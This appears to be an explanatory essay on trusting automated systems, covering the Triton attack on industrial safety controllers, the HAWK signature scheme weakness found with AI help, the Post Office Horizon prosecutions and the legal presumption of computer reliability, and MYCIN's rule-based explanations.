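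Dragos was more cautious, writing in December 2017 that nobody yet knew exactly what Triton meant for safety. Someone who can alter a plant's safety controllers can stop the plant fairly easily, but causing physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the process, and other layers of protection may still prevent the worst damage. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion was imminent, but it doesn't rebut FireEye's point, because intruders who only wanted to stop the plant had no need to keep trying after June.

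In March 2022, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The announcement, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal, which would have allowed them to damage it and injure people nearby. No court has tested the allegation. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) had already linked the intrusion to a Russian government-owned institute with high confidence.

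None of this establishes that the intruders had decided to cause an explosion. They may have wanted the option of causing one in some later conflict. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same attacker had also broken into a second facility, where FireEye was responding to the intrusion.

### When one in a million stops being true

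Dragos points out that a safety system can lose its security without becoming unsafe, as long as it still fails safely. This happened at Petro Rabigh, where the intruders got into the controllers and the plant still shut down. But engineers cannot use the usual calculations to work out how far they can rely on a compromised system to fail safely.

Take two protective channels, $A$ and $B$, that each fail once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs the protection to act. The probability that both fail on the same demand is

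$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that $B$ fails given that $A$ has failed. For independent channels this is still 1 in 1,000, which gives the familiar one in a million.

Now suppose that an attacker can reach both channels by the same route and disable them together. Given that the attacker has disabled $A$, the probability that $B$ is also out of action is 1. Let $q$ be the probability that such an attack is in force when a demand comes. Then the probability of losing both channels is

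$$q + (1-q) \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

If $q$ is only 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times worse than the safety calculation gives. A third channel would cut the accidental part to one in a billion, but if the attacker can reach that channel by the same route, the total only improves to about 1 in 10,000. Almost all the remaining risk comes from $q$, which spare equipment does not reduce.

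An engineer also cannot look up $q$ in a table of past failures, as they could for a valve, because it depends on who wants to attack the plant and what they know. An attacker who has also broken into the ordinary control system, as the intruders at Petro Rabigh apparently had, could disable the protection and then create the dangerous condition. The demand and the failure would then happen together, so an average over many ordinary days is a poor guide to the danger.

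Safety engineers know that a single cause, such as a flood or the failure of a shared power supply, can take out two channels at once, and careful engineers check for such causes. But an attacker searches for them too, and needs only one that the engineers missed.

The three processors in a Triconex controller have the same limitation. They protect well against a random fault in one of them, but if all three run the same wrong program, they will all produce the same wrong answer. Redundancy did help to catch the intruders in August because their code failed a check, but better code might have passed it.

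### Two professions, one controller

Safety and security engineers also want different things done to the same machine. Menon and Vidalis's *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* lists many of these conflicts, several of which arose, or could easily have arisen, at Petro Rabigh.

The disagreement over updates is especially sharp for a controller that prevents explosions. Safety rules require engineers to recheck a program after changing it, and the check must be more rigorous the more important the program is to safety, so rechecking this controller takes time. The rules also discourage changes to the tools that engineers use to write the program. Menon and Vidalis point out that an attacker can exploit this if they know a company will leave those tools unpatched throughout a long project.

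Even good security measures can conflict with safety requirements. Attackers can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to encrypt messages, and one defence is to add random delays. Those delays make it harder for a safety engineer to show that the controller will always react within a fixed time.

Dragos explains that safety controllers often came with built-in accounts that their owners could not switch off, so that an administrator could always take control in an emergency. Like the door that must open in a fire, such an account can also let in an intruder who discovers it. Schneider removed the accounts from its newer Triconex models.

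The two professions also react differently when something goes wrong. A security team typically wants to isolate a compromised machine and study it, while a safety team first wants the whole plant in a safe state, because disconnecting one part may be dangerous. Removing a suspect processor for testing after the June shutdown was a sensible way to look for a mechanical fault, but by Schneider's account it destroyed the evidence of the attack.

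Safety and security engineers also disagree about publicity. Safety engineers share reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Security engineers worry that a report will teach attackers, and Dragos has a policy of never being the first to reveal an industrial threat publicly. It told its customers and the American government about Triton before publishing a report, which warned that the methods were now a blueprint for other attackers. But other owners of the same equipment also stood to benefit from an early warning, so neither approach is clearly right.

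Finally, safety and security engineers accept risk on different terms. British law requires a company to reduce safety risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so it must adopt a protective measure unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. For security, operators of essential services must by law take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and within those limits each organisation decides how much risk to accept. A company can accept some chance of losing its sales records, but it has much less freedom to accept a chance of a burner exploding. A break-in at a safety controller is both a security risk and a safety risk. Safety engineers can often estimate the probability of their part of it, but security engineers mostly decline to because so much depends on the attacker's motives. A manager with one budget for both therefore has to compare a numerical estimate with a security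 engineer's opinion.

### How engineers try to reconcile them

Menon and Vidalis recommend settling each conflict in favour of one side, then adding a layer of protection to make up for what the other side loses. For example, a plant that cannot update a controller until its next planned shutdown can restrict who can access it in the meantime. The advice is sensible, but they leave testing it on a real system to future work.

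The most direct remedy is to keep the safety system separate from everything else, which restores some of the independence that the one-in-a-million figure depends on. Dragos compares several arrangements. Many plants put the safety controllers on the same network as the ordinary ones. This saves wiring and lets operators see all the data in one place, but it also gives an intruder on that network a path to the safety controllers. A plant can instead install a barrier that lets data out of the safety system but no commands in. Engineers must then walk to a particular workstation to change the safety program, which is a minor inconvenience if they rarely change it. Complete separation is even more secure, but the plant may be unable to use the safety sensors' readings for everyday control.

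Simple physical measures help too. Engineers can reprogram the kind of controller installed at Petro Rabigh only when a key switch on the front is in the programming position, and somebody had left it there while the plant was running. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to remove the key and lock it away, and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. Unlike the Therac-25's numbered malfunction messages, this alarm would identify a specific problem that operators could fix. It would lose its value at a plant that left the switch in the programming position all year, because the alarm would always be on.

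A protective device with no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, avoids the shared route. It does the same job as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, and nobody can reprogram it over a network.

### HAWK, a design that stayed the same

Security, unlike a valve's failure rate, depends on what people know about the system, so a system can become less secure even if none of its parts change. Between June and August, the intruders got better at dealing with Petro Rabigh's controllers, although the controllers themselves had not got worse.

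HAWK is a cleaner example because it is pure mathematics and has no parts to wear out. It is a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone can check who sent it and whether it has been altered. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use, and entered it in a selection process run by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May 2026 that HAWK had reached the third round after 18 months of evaluation. A mailing-list discussion, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quotes NIST's warning that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed fuller understanding.

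HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The scheme disguises a highly structured lattice, and a forger has to recognise the original shape under the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would reduce the forger's work to about its square root or less, which halves the number of bits of security. They nevertheless presented their results as grounds for confidence in the revised assumption behind HAWK.

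Then, on 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found such a symmetry. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed about 60 hours and 100,000 dollars' worth of computing. The researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

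HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size. But as the cryptographer's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, the whole reason for HAWK was that it was more efficient than its rivals, and larger keys would have removed that advantage.

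The weakness had been in HAWK from the beginning but was only discovered in 2026. For anyone choosing a signature scheme, a newly discovered weakness is much the same as a new one, because they can only judge a scheme by what reviewers have failed to break. That depends on how good the reviewers are as well as on the design.

The model's part in this is easy to exaggerate. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. According to the blog post, too, the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. But that is not very reassuring if such thorough work now costs 100,000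 dollars and takes less than three days.

HAWK was not a black box either. Its designers had published exactly how it worked, but experts who could read every line of the design missed the flaw for two years. Publishing the design did allow outsiders to find the flaw before anyone had put HAWK into use.

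## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in about September 1999. Unlike the experts who reviewed HAWK, the branch operators had no chance to study the system's design. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real, held the branch operators liable, and prosecuted many of them for dishonesty.

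Most of those prosecuted were sub-postmasters, who run a branch under a contract with the Post Office. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, cites a reported figure of more than 900 people convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and some 236 went to prison. The Post Office brought cases itself in England and Wales until autumn 2013.

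On these figures, convictions had risen to six or seven times their old yearly rate. The rise was a good reason to check Horizon, but it did not prove that the system was wrong, because a better accounting system would also catch more thieves.

The main check on Horizon came through a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the detailed part of his ruling on the software, the judge examined 29 alleged bugs one by one (Fraser, 2019). Courts began to quash convictions in 2020, and an Act of Parliament quashed them in bulk on 24 May 2024.

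### What a sub-postmaster could see

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction changes two totals by equal and opposite amounts. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash goes up by £8.40 and its stock goes down by the same amount. If someone enters only half of a transaction, the books stop balancing and the mistake shows up quickly.

Balanced books can still be wrong about the world, so someone also has to count the cash. A shortfall is the difference between what the books predict and what is in the branch:

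$$\text{shortfall} = (\text{opening cash} + \text{recorded receipts} - \text{recorded payments}) - \text{cash counted}$$

A sub-postmaster could recount the cash, but the expected total was calculated from amounts recorded by Horizon. A £1,000 shortfall appears if a thief takes £1,000 in cash. The same shortfall appears if the software records a £1,000 receipt that never happened, because the expected total is then £1,000 too high.

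To tell them apart, the sub-postmaster had to find the bad entry among everything the branch had done since the last good count. Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, explained that this is hard because several mistakes may have piled up over a long interval, leaving no single telltale number to look for. The sub-postmaster also didn't know which faults the software was prone to, because Fujitsu, which supplied it, did not share its records of them.

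In 2010, one bug made unresolved discrepancies disappear from the counter at about 60 branches, mostly between August and October, although they remained in the branches' accounts on the central system. This happened when a sub-postmaster began to close an accounting period, pressed "cancel" when the screen offered to move the discrepancy into a holding account, and then closed the period in the same session. The final report contained no explicit warning.

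The Post Office argued that this required an unusual sequence of events. Fraser reasonably disagreed, since people who see an unexpected discrepancy may well press "cancel" to look again.

### Four receipts for one pouch of cash

The Dalmellington bug, named after the branch where it was found in October 2015, shows how Horizon could report a false shortfall. It affected sub-postmasters who ran a main branch and an "outreach" service, such as a van or a village hall open for half a day a week. They moved cash between the two in barcoded pouches, and Horizon recorded each transfer.

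The sub-postmaster at Dalmellington wanted to transfer £8,000. Horizon ran its screens from small programs called scripts and kept a list of unfinished ones. When the system forced a user to log out, the log-out script should have closed the log-on script properly, but instead left it on the list. The user then logged back in and recorded the transfer. The software treated a job as done only if the list was empty, so the old script caused it to treat the transfer as unfinished and leave the pouch screen open with the "enter" key working. Each further press recorded the same pouch again and printed another receipt.

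The sub-postmaster pressed "enter" three more times. In the accounts of whoever received the pouch, the result would look like this:

| Times recorded | Cash received, according to Horizon | Cash actually received | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Double-entry bookkeeping offers little protection here, because a second copy of a whole transaction balances just as well as the first.

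Fujitsu searched for pouches whose barcodes appeared more than once and found 112 possible cases since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Yet neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had realised before 2015 that there was a bug. During the trial, the Post Office's barrister pointed out that an outsider could not tell a repeat caused by the software from one caused by a person accidentally entering the pouch twice. He meant this to help the Post Office, but Fraser thought it helped the claimants. Fraser was surely right, because if the software's mistakes look exactly like the user's, the figures cannot show whether the software or the user caused a particular one.

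On the evidence before the court, no sub-postmaster had to pay for a shortfall caused by the Dalmellington bug. The Post Office or the sub-postmaster corrected 108 of the 112 entries at the time, and the Post Office argued that the two largest of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, had a different cause. So the bug explains how a false shortfall could arise, but not any particular conviction.

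The corrections also show that an independent record makes errors easier to catch. Staff could compare one place's record of cash sent with another's record of cash received, and Worden said the Post Office used this process of checking and correction 20,000 times a year. An ordinary cash sale at the counter has no sender keeping a separate record, so a false entry there would be much harder to catch.

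### A balance from the year before

Another bug caused damage a year after the transactions involved. Branches divide their accounts into "stock units", which are separate tills or stocks. Late in 2010, some branches deleted a stock unit that had been used for entries in the local suspense account, which holds unresolved discrepancies. In July 2011, Fujitsu changed its rules for archiving old data, and the change accidentally left those entries in a table that Horizon used to draw up branch statements.

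The accounting periods had the same numbers every year. When the same period number recurred in late 2011, Horizon used the old entries to calculate the next opening balance of the suspense account. The sub-postmaster then had to clear a sum that belonged to the previous year. One branch had a false loss of £9,799.88 and another had a false gain of £3,100.

The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them to the Post Office, which could see the effect in its own system. The Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to find the cause, so the problem returned a year later. This time Fujitsu received a branch's report, on 25 February 2013. It found the cause by 28 February and eventually identified 14 affected branches.

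The problem had lasted for more than a year, but once it reached people with access to the data, they explained it in three days. This is good support for the claim that reasons help people repair machines. As with the Therac-25, though, users noticed that something was wrong, and engineers with the code worked out why.

### Who held the records

Fujitsu could find the cause because Horizon kept an audit trail, a log of the transactions in each branch. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, explained in 2013 how this log would have exposed the suspense account bug. Adding the logged transactions to the closing figures from the previous statement would give the correct balance, which would differ from the one on the screen.

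The Post Office often looked at Credence, a management data system, instead of the audit data, and told the court that this was sufficient. The claimants said that only the audit data was accurate. Fraser concluded that Credence would have been wrong in the case of the suspense account bug. An investigator who relied on it would have seen the same false figure that Horizon showed.

Records of earlier faults would also have been useful. The Callendar Square bug came from Riposte, the software that stored data and passed messages in the first version of Horizon. When Riposte failed to copy data properly, a transfer of cash between two stock units could go through twice. Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu employee, wrote in February 2006 that the underlying problem had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. Fraser found that the bug's effects lasted from 2000 to 2010, which was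 most of the period in which the Post Office was prosecuting sub-postmasters, and that nobody had told them about it.

Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts. After the 2010 bug that hid discrepancies, the Post Office corrected the affected accounts by sending out "transaction corrections", but in one case Fujitsu entered the correction in the branch's accounts itself. There is no reason to think this correction was wrong. Still, if someone outside a branch can alter its accounts, an entry in them no longer proves what the people inside did. A court would need a log of who made each change, preferably one that neither the sub-postmaster nor Fujitsu could edit.

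Horizon mostly added up sums of money, and people had written every rule it followed, so it was not mysterious in the way a neural network is. It was a black box to sub-postmasters because other people held the code and the records.

### Reliable on average

Horizon was also right nearly all the time. Coyne, the claimants' own expert, agreed under cross-examination that the version then in use was "relatively robust". He and Worden also agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Both can be true because Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day.

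Suppose, purely for illustration, that one transaction in ten million produced a false shortfall. Horizon would then be right 99.99999% of the time, and it would still produce about four false shortfalls a week, or roughly 200 a year. But prosecutors do not choose transactions at random. They start from shortfalls, so the relevant probability is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{shortfall}) = \frac{F}{F + R}$$

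where $F$ is the number of false shortfalls and $R$ the number of real ones. If theft and carelessness caused another 200 a year, half of all shortfalls would be false. The true numbers are unknown, and the Post Office did catch and correct many errors. But a court that hears only that a system is very reliable has learned almost nothing about $F$ compared with $R$, and that ratio is what matters to the person in the dock.

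### Who knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report on 8 July 2025. That volume mainly covers the harm to victims and their compensation, but its introduction also sets out who knew about the errors.

Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the national launch that Horizon could show losses and gains that were not real. Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, either knew this about the first version or at least should have known. He found that a number of employees at both organisations knew it about the second version, introduced in 2010. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". According to the Inquiry, the prosecutors in every case stated or implied that the data was wholly reliable.

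"Should have known" is a weaker charge than "knew", and the first volume leaves the detailed case against individuals to later ones. But the charge still rules out the most charitable explanation, that nobody had reason to doubt the figures. Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and their complaints met the same kind of denial that hospitals had received from the maker of the Therac-25.

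The Horizon case complicates the claim that people need reasons in order to trust a machine to the right degree. Many sub-postmasters rightly distrusted Horizon, but this did not help them. The Post Office and the courts relied on it too much, and the sub-postmasters needed reasons mainly to convince other people.

The rest of the report is late. In mid-2026, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), on the news site Post Office Scandal, reported that the Inquiry was still writing to people it planned to criticise, which it must do before publishing. That process was due to last until at least 31 August, so publication was impossible before September and looked very unlikely even then. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's 21 October announcement, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, covers compensation, which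 had passed £1.7 billion, but does not mention a final report.

The police are also waiting for it before they recommend charges. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028.

No one can assume that the software is sound now, either. Williams first assumed that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust than earlier ones, but he wrote in 2025 that this assumption might no longer be fully justified.

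### The presumption that the computer was working

A change in the law in 2000 made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's statement in court to show that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect it was inaccurate because of improper use. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any malfunction had not affected the statement.

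The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Since the repeal, courts in England and Wales have applied a common-law presumption, developed by judges, that a computer was working correctly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it was.

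Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that, without access to the system, the defence is unlikely to have the evidence to meet even the seemingly low standard of "may not have been". Baroness Chakrabarti, a lawyer and Labour peer, made a similar point in February 2026, saying that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation, "let alone look in the black box" (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

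If prosecutors had charged someone over the false £24,000 in the Dalmellington example, the defendant could have said that they sent one pouch, and perhaps produced four receipts. The prosecution would have replied that the defendant had entered the pouch four times. To answer that, the defence would have needed to know that the software could leave the screen open after a forced log-out. Even Fujitsu didn't know this until late 2015, so disclosing a list of known bugs would not have helped. The defence would have needed the raw logs, an expert to read them, and enough time to work out a fault that Fujitsu had missed.

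Some critics think the presumption was based on a mistake from the start. *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, a 2023 article quoted in Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, argues that the Commission misunderstood or misrepresented the experts it cited to support repeal. It adds that those experts all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

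### The case for keeping some presumption

The main argument for the presumption is the burden that removing it would place on the courts. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, accepted in February 2026 that it can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but warned that simply restoring section 69 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. In a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she said that courts receive text messages, emails, medical records and driver licensing agency printouts every day, and that a mobile phone is legally a computer. It would be absurd to call an engineer to prove that a phone had stored a text message properly when nobody disputed the message.

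CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a submission from a professional body for lawyers, replies that practitioners would soon settle on what proof a court expects, which would limit the burden over time. That seems plausible for common systems, where one good report might serve in many cases, but less so for unusual software that turns up in court once.

A second argument is that the real problem was how people handled the evidence, not the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a January 2025 press release, attributes the Post Office cases to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption could protect against people who mislead a court. Someone willing to hide a list of bugs may also be willing to certify that the system works.

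The history of an older program, Capture, partly supports this argument. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that some branches used Capture between 1992 and 2000, and that a 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found it was also likely to be faulty. Section 69, the stricter rule, was in force for nearly all of that time. In March 2026, the Labour peer Lord Beamish said he thought fewer than 30 people's cases were in question and that the first was going to the Court of Appeal. If those convictions prove unsafe, section 69 will have failed to prevent them.

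Even so, a duty to prove reliability would at least require an answer from the people who can give one. Someone would have to state that a specific system was reliable on a given date, and could face consequences if records later showed that it was not.

The best compromise is probably to demand proof only where the software produced the disputed fact. The government's call for evidence drew roughly this line. It would cover accounting programs such as Horizon and automated fraud detection, and leave out material that a device merely records, such as photographs and messages. It would also exclude breathalyser readouts, probably because there are so many drink-driving cases. That is odd, because a breathalyser calculates a figure that may be the main evidence against a driver. Levitt suggested asking instead whether a conviction would rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. That test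 would cover most Horizon cases without affecting routine prosecutions, though a court would have to decide early in the case how much depended on the computer.

The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025, and ten months later Levitt said the government was still evaluating the replies. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment to restore section 69 and replaced it with a narrower one. By the debate on 10 March 2026, peers who had met the minister expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. One of them objected that this would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how people accused because of a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

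## MYCIN, a medical program that could say why

In 1972, researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program for advising doctors on severe infections. It was an early expert system, a program that works from specialists' knowledge written down as rules. Doctors could ask it where its conclusions had come from, which sub-postmasters could not do with Horizon. MYCIN's makers thought that explanations would make doctors more willing to accept its advice and would help specialists find mistakes in the rules.

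*Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collected the results of nearly a decade of work on MYCIN and related programs. Buchanan, Shortliffe and their colleagues were frank about what had gone wrong, but nearly all the evidence about MYCIN comes from the people who built it.

### From the goal to the evidence

A doctor treating a serious infection often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. The last version of MYCIN used about 500 if-then rules to narrow down the possibilities. Rule 009, for example, used the organism's shape and the result of its gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. If the organism was round and gram-negative, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

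The program reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could establish it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, and this continued until the program reached something only the doctor could supply, which it then asked for. The designers chose this method largely because the program could ask specific questions that needed only a word or two in reply, so it never had to interpret a doctor's free description of a patient. The drawback was that a doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it.

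Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with factors $X$ and $Y$, the combined factor is $X + Y(1 - X)$. Suppose that one rule gives 0.4 for *E. coli* and another gives 0.6. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.6 between the current factor and complete certainty, and the second closes 0.6 of that gap:

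$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.76$$

Taking the rules in the other order gives the same answer. A rule counts for less if its conditions are uncertain. MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition, so a rule with a factor of 0.8 that depended on a fact of certainty 0.8 contributed 0.64.

At first, a single piece of contrary evidence could outweigh a lot of supporting evidence. The early program totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine rules might bring the support for an organism to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would cut it to 0.199. MYCIN disregarded any conclusion that scored 0.2 or less, so one rule could cancel all the others. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, the team changed the formula in about 1977,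 and the same evidence then gave more than 0.99. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the method's theoretical limits and recommended a replacement based on probability theory.

The exact numbers mattered little in practice. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper, who both worked with the project, rounded the rules' certainty factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only three, probably because one drug works against many organisms.

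### WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation. When the program asks its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY instead of answering.

The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037 in English, starting with the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch it in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

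When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and shows that the category matters because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism, which was the original goal.

HOW goes down the chain instead. The doctor asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, and learns that Rule 027 gave this a certainty of 0.8. The doctor then asks the same about the gram stain, and the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question. A doctor who had typed in the wrong result would find the mistake there. Unlike the Therac-25's operators, who got a number they could not interpret, MYCIN's users could check the program's statements against the patient's notes.

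MYCIN could answer these questions because it kept a record of its work, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each entry lists a goal, the rules the program tried in pursuing it, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. WHY reads the tree upwards and HOW reads it downwards. Because the tree recorded failures, MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it answered that only Rule 033 could have identified streptococcus, and that this rule required a round organism.

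Such answers were faithful to the program's reasoning because the English rule on the screen was a direct translation of the rule the program had just used. Nobody needed a method like LIME, which infers a model's reasons from its behaviour without access to its internal workings.

This guarantee did not cover the code that decided which rules to try, because the explanation routines could read the rules but not that code. The programmers had written a separate description of it for the routines to use, so anyone who changed the code but forgot to update the description would have made some explanations false. The first version of MYCIN also chose drugs with ordinary program code instead of rules, and could not explain those choices the way it explained its diagnoses.

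### Correcting the rules with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis, who wrote much of the explanation system, also built TEIRESIAS, a program that used the same record to help a specialist correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) goes through a full session.

MYCIN has decided that a patient's blood infection is probably due to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other organisms, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS starts with the wrong answer and works back:

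1. It shows the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184, and asks whether the rule is correct. The expert says that it is, but that it should not have applied to this patient. It requires that the organism's category be unknown, and the expert thinks MYCIN should have worked out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.
2. TEIRESIAS shows the two rules that might have established that category and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert says that both rules are correct and that both were right to fail.
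3. The remaining possibility is that a rule is missing. TEIRESIAS asks for one that would let MYCIN conclude, for this patient, that the category is Enterobacteriaceae.

The expert types a rule in English. TEIRESIAS mistranslates it, partly because it takes the word "infection" in two senses, and the expert corrects the translation. TEIRESIAS then reports that similar rules usually include a condition on where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add one, and TEIRESIAS fills in the gut, the site recorded for this patient. When it reruns the case, all three mistakes are gone. Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule, which needed the category, now produces *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

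The expert never had to look at program code, and each question was narrow enough to answer. Davis contrasts this with asking a specialist what a program should know about patients in general, which is much harder. With TEIRESIAS, one person could work out when the program failed and also find the fault, whereas Hager, at Tyler, could work out when the Therac-25 failed but needed the manufacturer to find the fault in the code.

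But this was a demonstration, as Davis says. He created the fault by deleting a rule, which he picked because it would show off many of the program's abilities. He also played the expert, already knowing what was missing. The only test of the repair was to rerun the case that had prompted it, so the session does not show whether the new rule would have improved the advice for other patients. It might not have, because TEIRESIAS chose the clause about the gut to fit this one patient, and Davis concedes that the right clause might have been more general.

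He also assumed that the code running the rules was sound and the rules were mostly complete. He thought it more useful to work on groups of rules early in a project, when whole areas of knowledge are missing.

### Good advice, and what doctors said they wanted

Whether doctors should have trusted MYCIN depends first on how good its advice was. In the team's first two evaluations, judges gave MYCIN approval ratings of about 75%, but they knew they were assessing a computer, and in the first evaluation there were signs that this made them stricter. Nobody knew, either, what rating a human specialist would have received.

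*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN prescribed treatment for each, and so did five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a fellow (a doctor training in the specialty), a resident and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

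| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most judges approved | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Five specialists together | 55.5% | 22 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

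MYCIN came first, but it beat the best of the five specialists by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it did as well as the specialists. The treatment the patients actually received also missed nothing, but it often used two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. The study covered only ten cases, and the judges disagreed enough that even a very good prescriber could not have scored close to 100%.

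This is good evidence that MYCIN's advice on meningitis was trustworthy. It has no bearing on the explanations, which the judges never saw.

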